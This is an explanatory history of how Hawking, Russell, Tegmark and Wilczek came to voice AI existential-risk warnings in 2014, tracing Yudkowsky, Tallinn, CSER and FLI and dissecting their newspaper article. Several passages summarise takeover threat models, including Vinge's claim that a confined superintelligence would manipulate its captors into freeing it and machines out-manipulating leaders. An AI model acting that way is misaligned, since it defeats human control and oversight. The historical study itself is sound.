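# Establishment scientists as public faces of AI risk concern after 2014

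## Who warned about AI before 2014

Some researchers consider advanced artificial intelligence an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They argue that machines much more capable than people might pursue goals that people do not share and could no longer correct. In April and May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published a version of this warning in newspapers. For more than a decade before that, the people who pressed the warning hardest in public were mostly singularitarians, who expect smarter-than-human machines to transform the world and want to bring that about safely. Their best-known writer on the danger was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who taught himself the subject and never went to college.

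### The first ideas

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how a superintelligence might arrive quickly. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He expected it, more probably than not, before the end of the twentieth century.

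The argument depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky later explained the arithmetic in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by the science journalist John Horgan. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the machine clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the gains build up to superintelligence. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and the total never passes δ/(1 − k). With k at one half, for example, all the later rounds together only double the first gain. Nobody knows k, and Yudkowsky told people who called the idea escapist that they couldn't find it by psychoanalysing the idea's believers.

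Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name, the Singularity, because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He quoted Good but complained that Good had not pursued the idea's most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would prevent harm. He argued that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its captors would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe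 would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build the more capable one. His main hope was that people might amplify their own intelligence through computers and networks before anyone built a superhuman AI.

Neither man was the first to warn about AI. Vinge quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people and at some stage take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology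 could make humans an endangered species, and asked researchers to give up some lines of work. Respected scientists had therefore raised the warning, but no one of their standing had made it a cause.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky and a few partners founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after it sold its conference (MIRI, 2013). Yudkowsky started from hope about superintelligence rather than alarm. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end. He hoped it would bring what he called Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and personality for every human being, in a life that never stops. But he also feared that superintelligences might have no particular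 reason to be fond of humanity, and then "we get broken up into spare atoms". He even allowed that the machines might be right and humanity wrong. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical, but that things had since become "a bit more complicated".

Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a self-improving AI built to keep humane goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and to anything such systems might later become. He therefore ruled out any solution that depends on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because it would work for a while and then fail completely. A cautious designer also assumes that nobody can restrain the AI by force, so safety has to come from the AI's goals. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and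 destroy us?* explained the term to lay readers as machines that will not wipe people out while pursuing their goals.

In 2001, Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about the dangers of AI. He discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. He replied that the example works only because every listener immediately recognises this behaviour as unfriendly. He thought that an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might need no compromises in its design.

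Little of this reached newspaper readers. Before the first Singularity Summit, in 2006, the *San Francisco Chronicle* represented Yudkowsky fairly, quoting him as saying that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very bad otherwise (the Center for Genetics and Society reposted the article). A year later, Fox News' *Scientists fear day computers become smarter than humans* said his greatest fear was that a brilliant inventor would create an amoral, self-improving AI that "turns hostile". That phrase, whether his or the reporter's, suggested something close to a robot rebellion, though Yudkowsky had devoted a long chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* to the mistake of attributing human motives such as retaliation to machines.

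### The Summits and Ray Kurzweil

The institute launched the Summits as annual conferences with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had made the word "singularity" famous. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the second Summit, in San Francisco. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported more than 800 at the fourth, in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Speakers in New York included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing.

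*The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history from 2013, describes the Summit as the institute's main publicity tool. Well-known speakers lent some of their seriousness to the institute, "if not its views", simply by going on stage, and most of them talked about whatever interested them. The singularitarians were therefore borrowing prestige years before 2014, but Hawking and the other three put their names to the warning itself.

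Kurzweil was more famous than Yudkowsky and more optimistic. He expected technology to keep accelerating along predictable curves, humans to merge with machines, and some people now alive to live indefinitely. Yudkowsky disagreed with nearly all of this. In an essay on three schools of Singularity thought, Yudkowsky (2007) assigned Kurzweil to "Accelerating Change", Vinge to "Event Horizon" (nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do), and Good and himself to "Intelligence Explosion". He argued that the schools' basic claims support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes both that the future stays predictable and that smarter designers would not speed up progress. In the interview with Horgan, he raised the disagreement most relevant to a warning about AI. He said that he did not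 think outcomes were good by default, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times.

Hardly anyone outside the circle distinguished Kurzweil from Yudkowsky. Fox News called Kurzweil the director of the Singularity Institute. He was on its board for a time, but a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had looked through the minutes said that, because of a misunderstanding, he did not know this for most of the period. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and later admitted that the interview had gone badly. Kurzweil titled a chapter of his book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". According to LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, others came to use the word for anyone who predicts a singularity.

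### How people received them

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky insisted that the Singularity was a natural event with nothing mystical about it. He asked anyone who connected it with a religious apocalypse to keep quiet about that, because "if we go public we're going to get a lot of loonies". The religious interpretation spread anyway. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted Horgan's judgment in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". *Waiting for the Rapture*, in the same special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, attributed belief in the singularity to a wish to escape death. In 2010, Horgan's *Singularity Schtick* in *Scientific American* used the word "cult" and called the Summit a "revival meeting".

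These attacks fell mostly on Kurzweil and on immortality. The *Spectrum* essay acknowledged versions of the singularity that didn't promise everlasting life but directed its scorn at those that did, and Horgan's 2010 piece does not mention the danger from AI. Both writers also complained that coverage in the science press and in a long *New York Times* article on Kurzweil was far too kind. Singularitarians before 2014 therefore had plenty of publicity, some of it friendly, but from the institute's point of view it was for the wrong idea.

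In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the director of the Singularity Institute, opened a discussion titled *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. He described a possible supporter who had sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading further, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary never mentioned. A friend in Britain avoided the word because the people he knew thought it "a bit mental". One commenter knew of a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute for its name alone. These are anecdotes from people already inclined to blame the name. Another commenter asked whether that academic would have been any more persuaded after reading on, given that many of the institute's other premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity.

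That exchange matters for what happened in 2014. If the name and the company were the obstacle, the same argument could succeed once somebody else made it. A new speaker would not be enough if the obstacle was the premises.

### Eminence and expertise

In this report, an establishment scientist is a researcher with high standing in a recognised discipline and institution, whether or not that discipline is AI. Domain expertise means knowledge of the field a claim is about. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had both when he signed the 2014 article. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek owed their standing to physics. Yudkowsky had no academic standing but had written about AI risk for a decade, and whether that amounts to domain expertise depends on how the domain is defined.

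The sociologist Vassilis Galanos centred his study of the years after 2014, *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), on the distinction between prestigious commentators' "undeniable" expertise in other fields and their "questionable" knowledge of AI. The description fits Hawking but not Russell. The objection predates the warnings Galanos criticises. IEEE Spectrum had blamed credulous reporting about the singularity on the impressive achievements of its advocates, usually in unrelated fields, and Horgan had remarked that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists but found resurrection and reincarnation no more credible as a result.

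### Two claims to test

Accounts of 2014 tend to combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that scientists, because of their prestige, replaced the singularitarians as the public voices warning about AI. The second is that the scientists also changed the arguments the public heard.

If scientists displaced the singularitarians as the public voices of AI risk, then after 2014 reporters and officials should have gone to the scientists for the warning, cited their standing as a reason to listen, and turned to Yudkowsky's circle less than before. It would count against this claim if the singularitarians kept or enlarged their audience while the scientists found a new one, because the scientists would then have joined them rather than replaced them. Timing alone is weak evidence, because AI was advancing quickly and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published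 his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, so some of the new attention would probably have come anyway. The case would be harder to judge if the singularitarians vanished from the headlines but went on supplying the money and the ideas.

Showing that the arguments changed after 2014 requires comparing texts. The evidence for a change is stronger if the intelligence explosion became less prominent and gave way to reasons that Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had not given. It is weaker if the scientists, though better known, mostly repeated those three. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any sober warning would look new compared with what newspaper readers had heard before 2014, much of which was Kurzweil on living forever. The stricter comparison is with what Yudkowsky and his colleagues were arguing by 2012, when they had already begun to drop the word "singularity".

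## How the scientists were brought in

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was the main link between the singularitarians and the eminent scientists who took up their warning. In 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Popular Science reported that Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He e-mailed Yudkowsky, met him in California for a four-hour talk, and then gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

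Tallinn's own account differs from the magazine's only on when he started reading Yudkowsky's writing. He told Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, that he found it during a lawsuit over Skype in 2009, while looking for something important to do. The magazine's dates also put the meeting in about 2009. Yudkowsky's claim that AI will not turn out well by default impressed him, and he accepted the argument without needing a famous scientist to vouch for it.

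He soon decided he could contribute his reputation as well as his money. He told Edge that he internalised the arguments, put them in his own words and used his "street credibility" to give talks and meet people. He also introduced the organisations he supported to one another. He admitted that such warnings attract cranks, and thought it very dangerous that people lumped careful researchers in with them.

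Tallinn's work on Skype gave him access to many people, but it did not give him academic standing. At a conference meal in Jesus College, Cambridge, which the Popular Science reporter attended, an older guest asked everyone at the table where they had gone to university. Tallinn said Tartu, and the guest was not impressed.

### The Cambridge centre

In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up the Bertrand Russell professorship at Cambridge. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the *New York Times*, that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with a career in software. He already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist who was then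 master of Trinity College and had been president of the Royal Society. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles". He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and in 2012 the three of them proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn gave nearly $200,000 to start it.

Price said openly that he wanted to lend the subject the University of Cambridge's standing. In the university's announcement, he asked what better place there was to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". He told the Associated Press, in remarks that Gizmodo picked up, that people tended to regard the worry as "a flakey concern" and that he hoped to push it forward among respectable scientists. He argued that nobody knows how large the risks are and that, if they are significant, it is an additional danger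 that they stay outside serious research for what he called "sociological reasons".

Price's argument is a case for studying the risk, even if the risk turns out to be small. He wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and that he had no great expertise. In a later interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, he called himself an "enabler" and his work "academic engineering", by which he meant building the community of researchers that the problem would need.

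Neither the university's announcement nor Price's essay mentions Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute. Both credit the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good, a Cambridge-trained colleague of Turing's and a much more respectable source. Price used an example that singularitarians would have recognised, an automated furniture factory that raises its output by seizing resources people need to survive, and attributed it to "people who worry about these things". The argument was therefore reaching newspaper readers, without the names of those who had recently developed it, more than a year before Hawking signed any statement on the subject.

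Yudkowsky's readers noticed the resemblance and did not seem to mind. *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, posted on LessWrong, found nothing in Price's essay that was new to the forum but noted with interest that the subject was getting mainstream attention. An earlier post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), said the centre "joins the others" and listed two days of coverage, including the BBC's. The readers saw an ally with better access to the press, which was a fair description at this stage.

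### "Gateway drugs"

CSER's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told Popular Science in 2018 that for him these subjects mostly help to legitimise the threat from AI, and called them "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came because of a danger they already accepted would stay because of superintelligence. When his neighbour at the Jesus College table tried to talk about the news, he said he was not interested in near-term risks.

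The remark describes one founder's motive, and his colleagues had others, so it would be too strong to call CSER a front. Price wrote about a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria and found AI risk far-fetched by comparison. Rees also worried mostly about biotechnology. For him, AI was a recent addition to a list of dangers he had been publicising for years.

Rees had set out that list in *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He was dismissive of singularitarians at the time. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter in a volume that Rees co-edited, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recount that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He also compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, much as Horgan and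 *IEEE Spectrum* did a few years later. Burden and colleagues consider his scepticism reasonable, because the ideas then had no formal framework or supporting observations.

Rees had long been convinced that new technology might end civilisation, and Price recruited him to an institution that took this possibility seriously. It is much less clear whether anyone persuaded him about superintelligence. The centre he lent his name to studied it among other things, and to support that work he only had to agree that somebody should look into it.

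### What an advisory board is for

CSER also recruited outside advisers, and the university's announcement cited the "luminaries" signing up as a sign of momentum. By the spring of 2014 its advisers included most of the people in this story. When the newspaper article appeared, CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* introduced Hawking, Stuart Russell and Tegmark as "CSER advisors" who had written the article with Wilczek. Three of the four authors therefore already had a formal tie to an institute that Tallinn had helped to found and fund, though this does not prove that CSER arranged the article.

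The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates both its founding and its launch event at MIT to May 2014, after the article had first appeared. Accounts of 2014 often give the institute (FLI) this role, but these dates don't quite fit. Its five founders were Tegmark, Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), Tallinn joined a panel at the launch with Wilczek, the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, and Andrew McAfee, who studies the effects of technology. The actor Alan Alda chaired the panel. Church also advised CSER. CSER and FLI shared a founder and several supporters from the start, and FLI is better understood as a second outlet for the same network.

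An eminent adviser usually does little of an institute's daily work. The institute gains a name that editors recognise, and it can share in the attention when the adviser speaks in public, as CSER did in May 2014. In return, the adviser gets a cause that already has staff, reading lists and people to consult, which matters to someone like Hawking, whose own research was on black holes. Hawking was a founding member of the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Although memorials tend to be generous, FLI's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* suggests that he did more than lend his name. It credits him with tirelessly helping FLI to promote long-term thinking, and its author, evidently Tegmark, marvelled that Hawking sometimes answered e-mails faster than his graduate students.

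Some advisers also supplied knowledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, told Sergay that advisers had guided the centre on species loss and engineered organisms, and that Price, Tallinn and Stuart Russell had raised the concern about AI systems that nobody could effectively control. When Sergay asked Price about technical safeguards, Price referred him to Russell's group at Berkeley for an authoritative answer. The same board could thus include both specialists and well-known public figures, and newspaper readers had no easy way to tell which members had the relevant expertise.

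### The nuclear scientists' example

Physicists had warned the world about a technology before. Tallinn told Popular Science he hoped AI researchers would follow the nuclear scientists of the 1940s, who he said could have plunged ahead in the name of innovation but "were more responsible than that". Those scientists did build the bomb, however, and organised against it mostly afterwards. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later, it put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, which shows how close the editors think humanity is to destroying itself. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed days before his death, warning that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Ten of its eleven signatories had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

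The people around CSER knew this history well. Price pointed out in his essay that his chair was named after a man who had spent his last years trying to prevent nuclear war. Hawking and Rees had both spoken for the *Bulletin* in January 2007, when it moved the clock from seven to five minutes before midnight. When they warned about AI, they were taking up a familiar public role with a new subject.

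The comparison fails because the two groups had different connections to the technology they warned about. The founders of the *Bulletin* had helped build the atomic bomb. They knew from their own work what it could do, they were speaking against their own achievement, and anyone who doubted them could look at Hiroshima. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek had not built any AI, and in 2014 nobody had built a superintelligence. The 1955 manifesto is a somewhat closer match, since only one of its signatories, Joseph Rotblat, had worked on the Manhattan Project, and he left it early. But most of the others were physicists writing about a consequence of physics, and the geneticist Hermann Muller had won his Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Of the four men who wrote the 2014 warning, only Stuart Russell was writing about his own discipline.

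Tallinn gave Edge a better example, the Manhattan Project scientists who asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He called their report, LA-602, the first solid piece of research on an existential risk, and dated it to six months before the first nuclear test. The report is actually from August 1946, a year after the test, though physicists had worked on the question earlier. Like a warning about superintelligence, LA-602 dealt with a disaster that had never happened, but it relied on a kind of calculation that nobody could make for an intelligence explosion. It compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger, so any fire would die out.

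### Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek

Hawking had been worried about machines since at least 2001. In September of that year the German magazine *Focus* asked him whether robots or genetically engineered superhumans were more likely to succeed humankind. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, a report for the *Independent*, reported him as saying that people should redesign their genes to avoid being overtaken by computers. Staff at Ray Kurzweil's website suspected a mistake and asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, explained that translation from English to German and back had distorted them. Hawking had presented genetic engineering as the slow option and had called it urgent to connect computers directly to the brain. But he did say that there was "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over".

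Hawking reasoned that a change to the human genome takes about eighteen years to show its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every eighteen months. In the time it takes to raise one altered generation, computers double twelve times and become about 4,000 times as powerful. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, judged Hawking's view of computer progress "essentially on target". This complicates any account in which sober scientists took over from singularitarians, because Hawking's fear rested on the same doubling of computing power as Kurzweil's optimism, and Hawking's remedy was close to the one Vinge had preferred in 1993.

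Hawking later gave the *Financial Times* nearly the same answer, including the figures of eighteen years and eighteen months. In the Oxford Martin School's copy of that report, *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he adds that AI would become a real danger if it could design improvements to itself. That is Good's idea, and it is missing from the 2001 reply, although Hawking may have believed it then and left it out of a short answer to a magazine. CSER and FLI gave Hawking an occasion to repeat his argument and may have improved it, but they plainly did not convert him.

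Tegmark was doing the recruiting by 2014. The Kurzweil Library's *Max Tegmark* (2013) lists a June 2013 talk on the future of life and what humanity must do to survive, and credits it to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. So he was in contact with Bostrom's group nearly a year before the article. It is less clear how Wilczek became involved. He worked in the same MIT physics department as Tegmark and spoke at FLI's launch, so the most likely guess is that a colleague asked him, but there is little evidence of what he thought about AI before then.

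### Stuart Russell

Russell's case matters most, since he was the only AI researcher among the four. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a question that had bothered him for decades. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which allowed for good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, he saw that many people had begun to doubt whether superhuman AI would be a good thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he was convinced that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

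He does not name the outsiders there, but he certainly knew of them. The 2010 edition discusses Good's intelligence explosion and cites Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. Either of its two authors might have written that passage, and citing an argument is not the same as accepting it. Still, it is hard to maintain that Russell reached his view without any help from singularitarians. He seems to have met their question early, left it open for years, and then answered it as a computer scientist. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that it was no great shock to find that his own field might endanger his species, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

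Russell's standing made a difference to other researchers. Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on AI, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert" and that, "unlike outside alarmists and futurists", Russell was a leading authority on AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by a blogger from Yudkowsky's own circle, expressed some pleasure that a top AI scientist was telling other top AI scientists they were wrong to dismiss the danger. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Pearl may have been persuaded by the book's arguments as well as by Russell's reputation. But he thought the difference between Russell and the outsiders was worth mentioning, which fits the suspicion of Muehlhauser's correspondents in 2012 that the messenger was part of the problem.

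Russell first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, before an audience of mostly retired people with no scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help to prevent the catastrophes and deliver eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. Then he asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and to compare the pandemonium this would cause with the response to AI. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He and his co-authors used that line again in newspapers the following spring.

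In April 2014 he was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio asked to interview him about *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. He had read only the reviews, because he was living in Paris and the film had not opened there yet.

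## The 2014 newspaper article, line by line

On his way home from Iceland, Russell stopped in Boston for a Defense Department meeting and took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing *Transcendence*. He recalls sitting in the second row and shrinking in his seat as activists who feared superintelligent AI shot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. The dying professor's mind is uploaded to a quantum supercomputer, where it soon surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world.

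Russell dates the article to 19 April 2014, when the Huffington Post, an American news site, published it. He calls it a review of the film, but the four authors mention only the film's title, two of its actors and one word of its script. The rest of the article, which is little more than 500 words long, is about real machines. They titled it *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). On 1 May Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published almost the same text in the *Independent*, a London newspaper.

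The Independent changed the title. Its headline began with Hawking's name and credited him with a quotation asking whether people are "taking AI seriously enough", a sentence that none of the four had written in the article. The line below the headline mentioned "a group of leading scientists", but the photograph's caption again named only Hawking.

The other changes were small. The film "debuts this weekend" in the American version but was already in cinemas in the London one. The American version had aliens send a "text message" instead of just a message, and it described the institutes that study the danger as "small", which the London version did not. The American version also ended by urging everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to think about the risks, and the London version left that phrase out.

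### Who wrote it

Russell does not say who wrote the first draft. He claims one sentence, about the biggest event in human history, and the alien message also comes from his Dulwich talk. Much of the rest sounds like Tegmark. In 2013 Edge asked its contributors what people should be worried about, and Tegmark replied with *Life As We Know It*. He wrote that "there's no physical law precluding particles from being arranged" into something that computes better than a brain. He credited Good with having "realized" in 1965 that superhuman machines could design better ones. He also imagined whoever controlled such machines "outsmarting all financial markets", out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders. The 2014 article repeats all of this with a few words changed. Tegmark had also ended his reply by calling people "curiously complacent", and the article has "complacency" in its title.

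The article's last line also contains a phrase Tegmark used when he announced the Future of Life Institute's first public event. In *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tegmark (2014) promised a discussion of ways to "improve the chances of reaping the benefits" of new technology while avoiding its dangers. A Swedish mathematician who had noticed the resemblance to Tegmark's earlier writing guessed at the time that Tegmark had started the project and written the article. The guess is a good one, but the shared wording shows only whose sentences went into the article. Somebody else could have had the idea or assembled the text.

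Hawking's name led the headline, but the article includes neither of the distinctive parts of his own case, the race between computers and genes and the plan to connect brains to computers. Wilczek's contribution is even harder to identify. He spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons at the institute's launch, so the sentence about weapons may be his.

### The argument in order

The authors begin with recent progress, citing self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They call these "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" and expect much more in the coming decades. The list is thin evidence for superintelligence, since none of these systems could design its own successor. The authors rely on the trend instead, but don't argue that it leads to machines that outthink people. Russell later pointed to better evidence,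 which the authors don't mention. From about 2011, deep learning, a method in which layered networks of simple units learn from examples, brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, image recognition and translation.

The authors then turn to the benefits of AI. They write that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. The same premise supports their warning, because if intelligence gave people their power over the world, a machine with more intelligence could end up with more power. They then write that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

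Before explaining why, they spend two sentences on nearer problems. Armed forces are considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets, and the UN and Human Rights Watch have called for a treaty to ban them. AI may also bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", as the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had emphasised in *The Second Machine Age*. These sentences show readers that the writers worry about ordinary problems too, but they don't support the claim about the last event in history, because a machine can kill people or take their jobs without being more intelligent than humans.

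The long-term argument starts from the premise that brains are arrangements of particles, and that no physical law stops other arrangements from computing better. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks minds are too special for a machine to match, provided that thinking is a kind of computation, as the article assumes. But it shows only that such machines are possible, not that they will arrive soon. No physical law rules out a spacecraft that travels at half the speed of light, and nobody expects one soon. In 2013 Tegmark had kept the two questions apart, writing that he had little doubt superhuman machines could exist but admitting that many experts were sceptical about their arriving any time soon. The 2014 article omits that admission, and the nearest it comes to a date is the "few decades" that the aliens give for their arrival.

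The authors give the intelligence explosion one sentence, writing that "an explosive transition is possible" because superhuman machines could keep improving their own design, "as Irving Good realised in 1965". They present Good's conjecture as a discovery by writing "realised", but nobody knew in 1965 or in 2014 whether the gains would keep growing. "Possible" is a careful word, though, and Tegmark had been less careful on his own, when he thought it "quite clear" that the effects would be explosive. His co-authors may have persuaded him to soften the claim.

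The same sentence uses the word "singularity" and credits Vinge. Two years earlier, Luke Muehlhauser had been collecting stories about people who took the Singularity Institute less seriously because of that word. Now Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek had signed an article that used it.

The authors then imagine such technology outsmarting markets, out-inventing researchers, out-manipulating leaders and "developing weapons we cannot even understand". In his essay, Tegmark had attributed most of this to "whoever or whatever controls this technology", which could have meant a company or a government, but in the article the technology acts alone. This change leads into the authors' best line, that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They leave that question open. Vinge had argued that a much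 faster mind would talk its captors into releasing it, but the authors give neither this nor any other reason to expect control to fail.

The article next imagines a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Would people reply "OK, call us when you get here" and promise to leave the lights on? According to the article, this is more or less what is happening with AI. In a later talk, Russell retold the joke as an exchange of e-mails in which humanity replies with an out-of-office notice.

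The comparison illustrates complacency well, but as an argument it assumes, without showing, that we would have as little control over AI's purposes as over those of aliens. Aliens would arrive with purposes of their own, and most readers have seen films in which those purposes are hostile. People will build AI, however, and can try to choose its purposes. Russell grants this in his book, where he writes that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say", but the article does not mention it. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that humanity would already be lost against such aliens, whereas it could still do something about AI.

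Finally, the authors complain that "little serious research" on these issues goes on outside a few non-profit institutes. They name CSER, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the former Singularity Institute) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They ask everyone to consider what to do now, but do not call for a law, treaty or pause on superintelligence.

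Three of the four authors advised CSER, as Moss (2014) pointed out in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, and Tegmark was a founder of FLI. The biographies printed with the article mention neither fact, so newspaper readers could not tell how close the authors were to these institutes. FLI had not yet launched in April, so it can hardly have been one of the few places doing serious research then. People often recommend their own organisations in opinion pieces, and the recommendation may have been right, but a line disclosing these ties would still have helped.

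The scientists acknowledged the singularitarians more openly than Cambridge's announcement of CSER or Price's essay, both of which had left out Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They credited Vinge as well as Good and listed MIRI beside two university centres. They did not mention Yudkowsky or explain that MIRI had worked on the problem for more than a decade, so only readers who knew the field would have recognised the listing as an endorsement of the earlier spokespeople. Even so, it counts against the simplest version of the displacement claim, because at this point the scientists were sending the singularitarians new readers.

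### The missing premise

In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A brain is an arrangement of matter that computes, and no physical law stops other arrangements from computing better.
2. AI is advancing quickly and attracting unprecedented investment, so people may build a machine that outthinks them within a few decades.
3. That machine could improve its own design repeatedly and pull far ahead.
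4. Intelligence brings power, so the machine could outdo people in finance, science, politics and war.
5. People might be unable to control it.
6. Building it might therefore be the last event in human history.
7. Hardly anyone is studying how to avoid this, so more people should.

The first five steps lead to a powerful machine that people might not control, but such a machine is not necessarily dangerous. Parents lose control of their children, some of whom grow up cleverer and stronger than they are, yet most parents come to no harm because their children care about them. To get from an uncontrolled machine to the end of human history, the authors must also assume that the machine's goals would probably clash with what people need. They neither state this premise nor give a reason for it.

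The premise is far from obvious. The young Yudkowsky had been sure of nearly the opposite, that a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical. But by 2014 there were published reasons to believe the premise, and Price had given one in the *New York Times* in 2013. He described an automated furniture factory that harms people without ill will, because it takes resources they need to live. One sentence like that would have helped the article a great deal.

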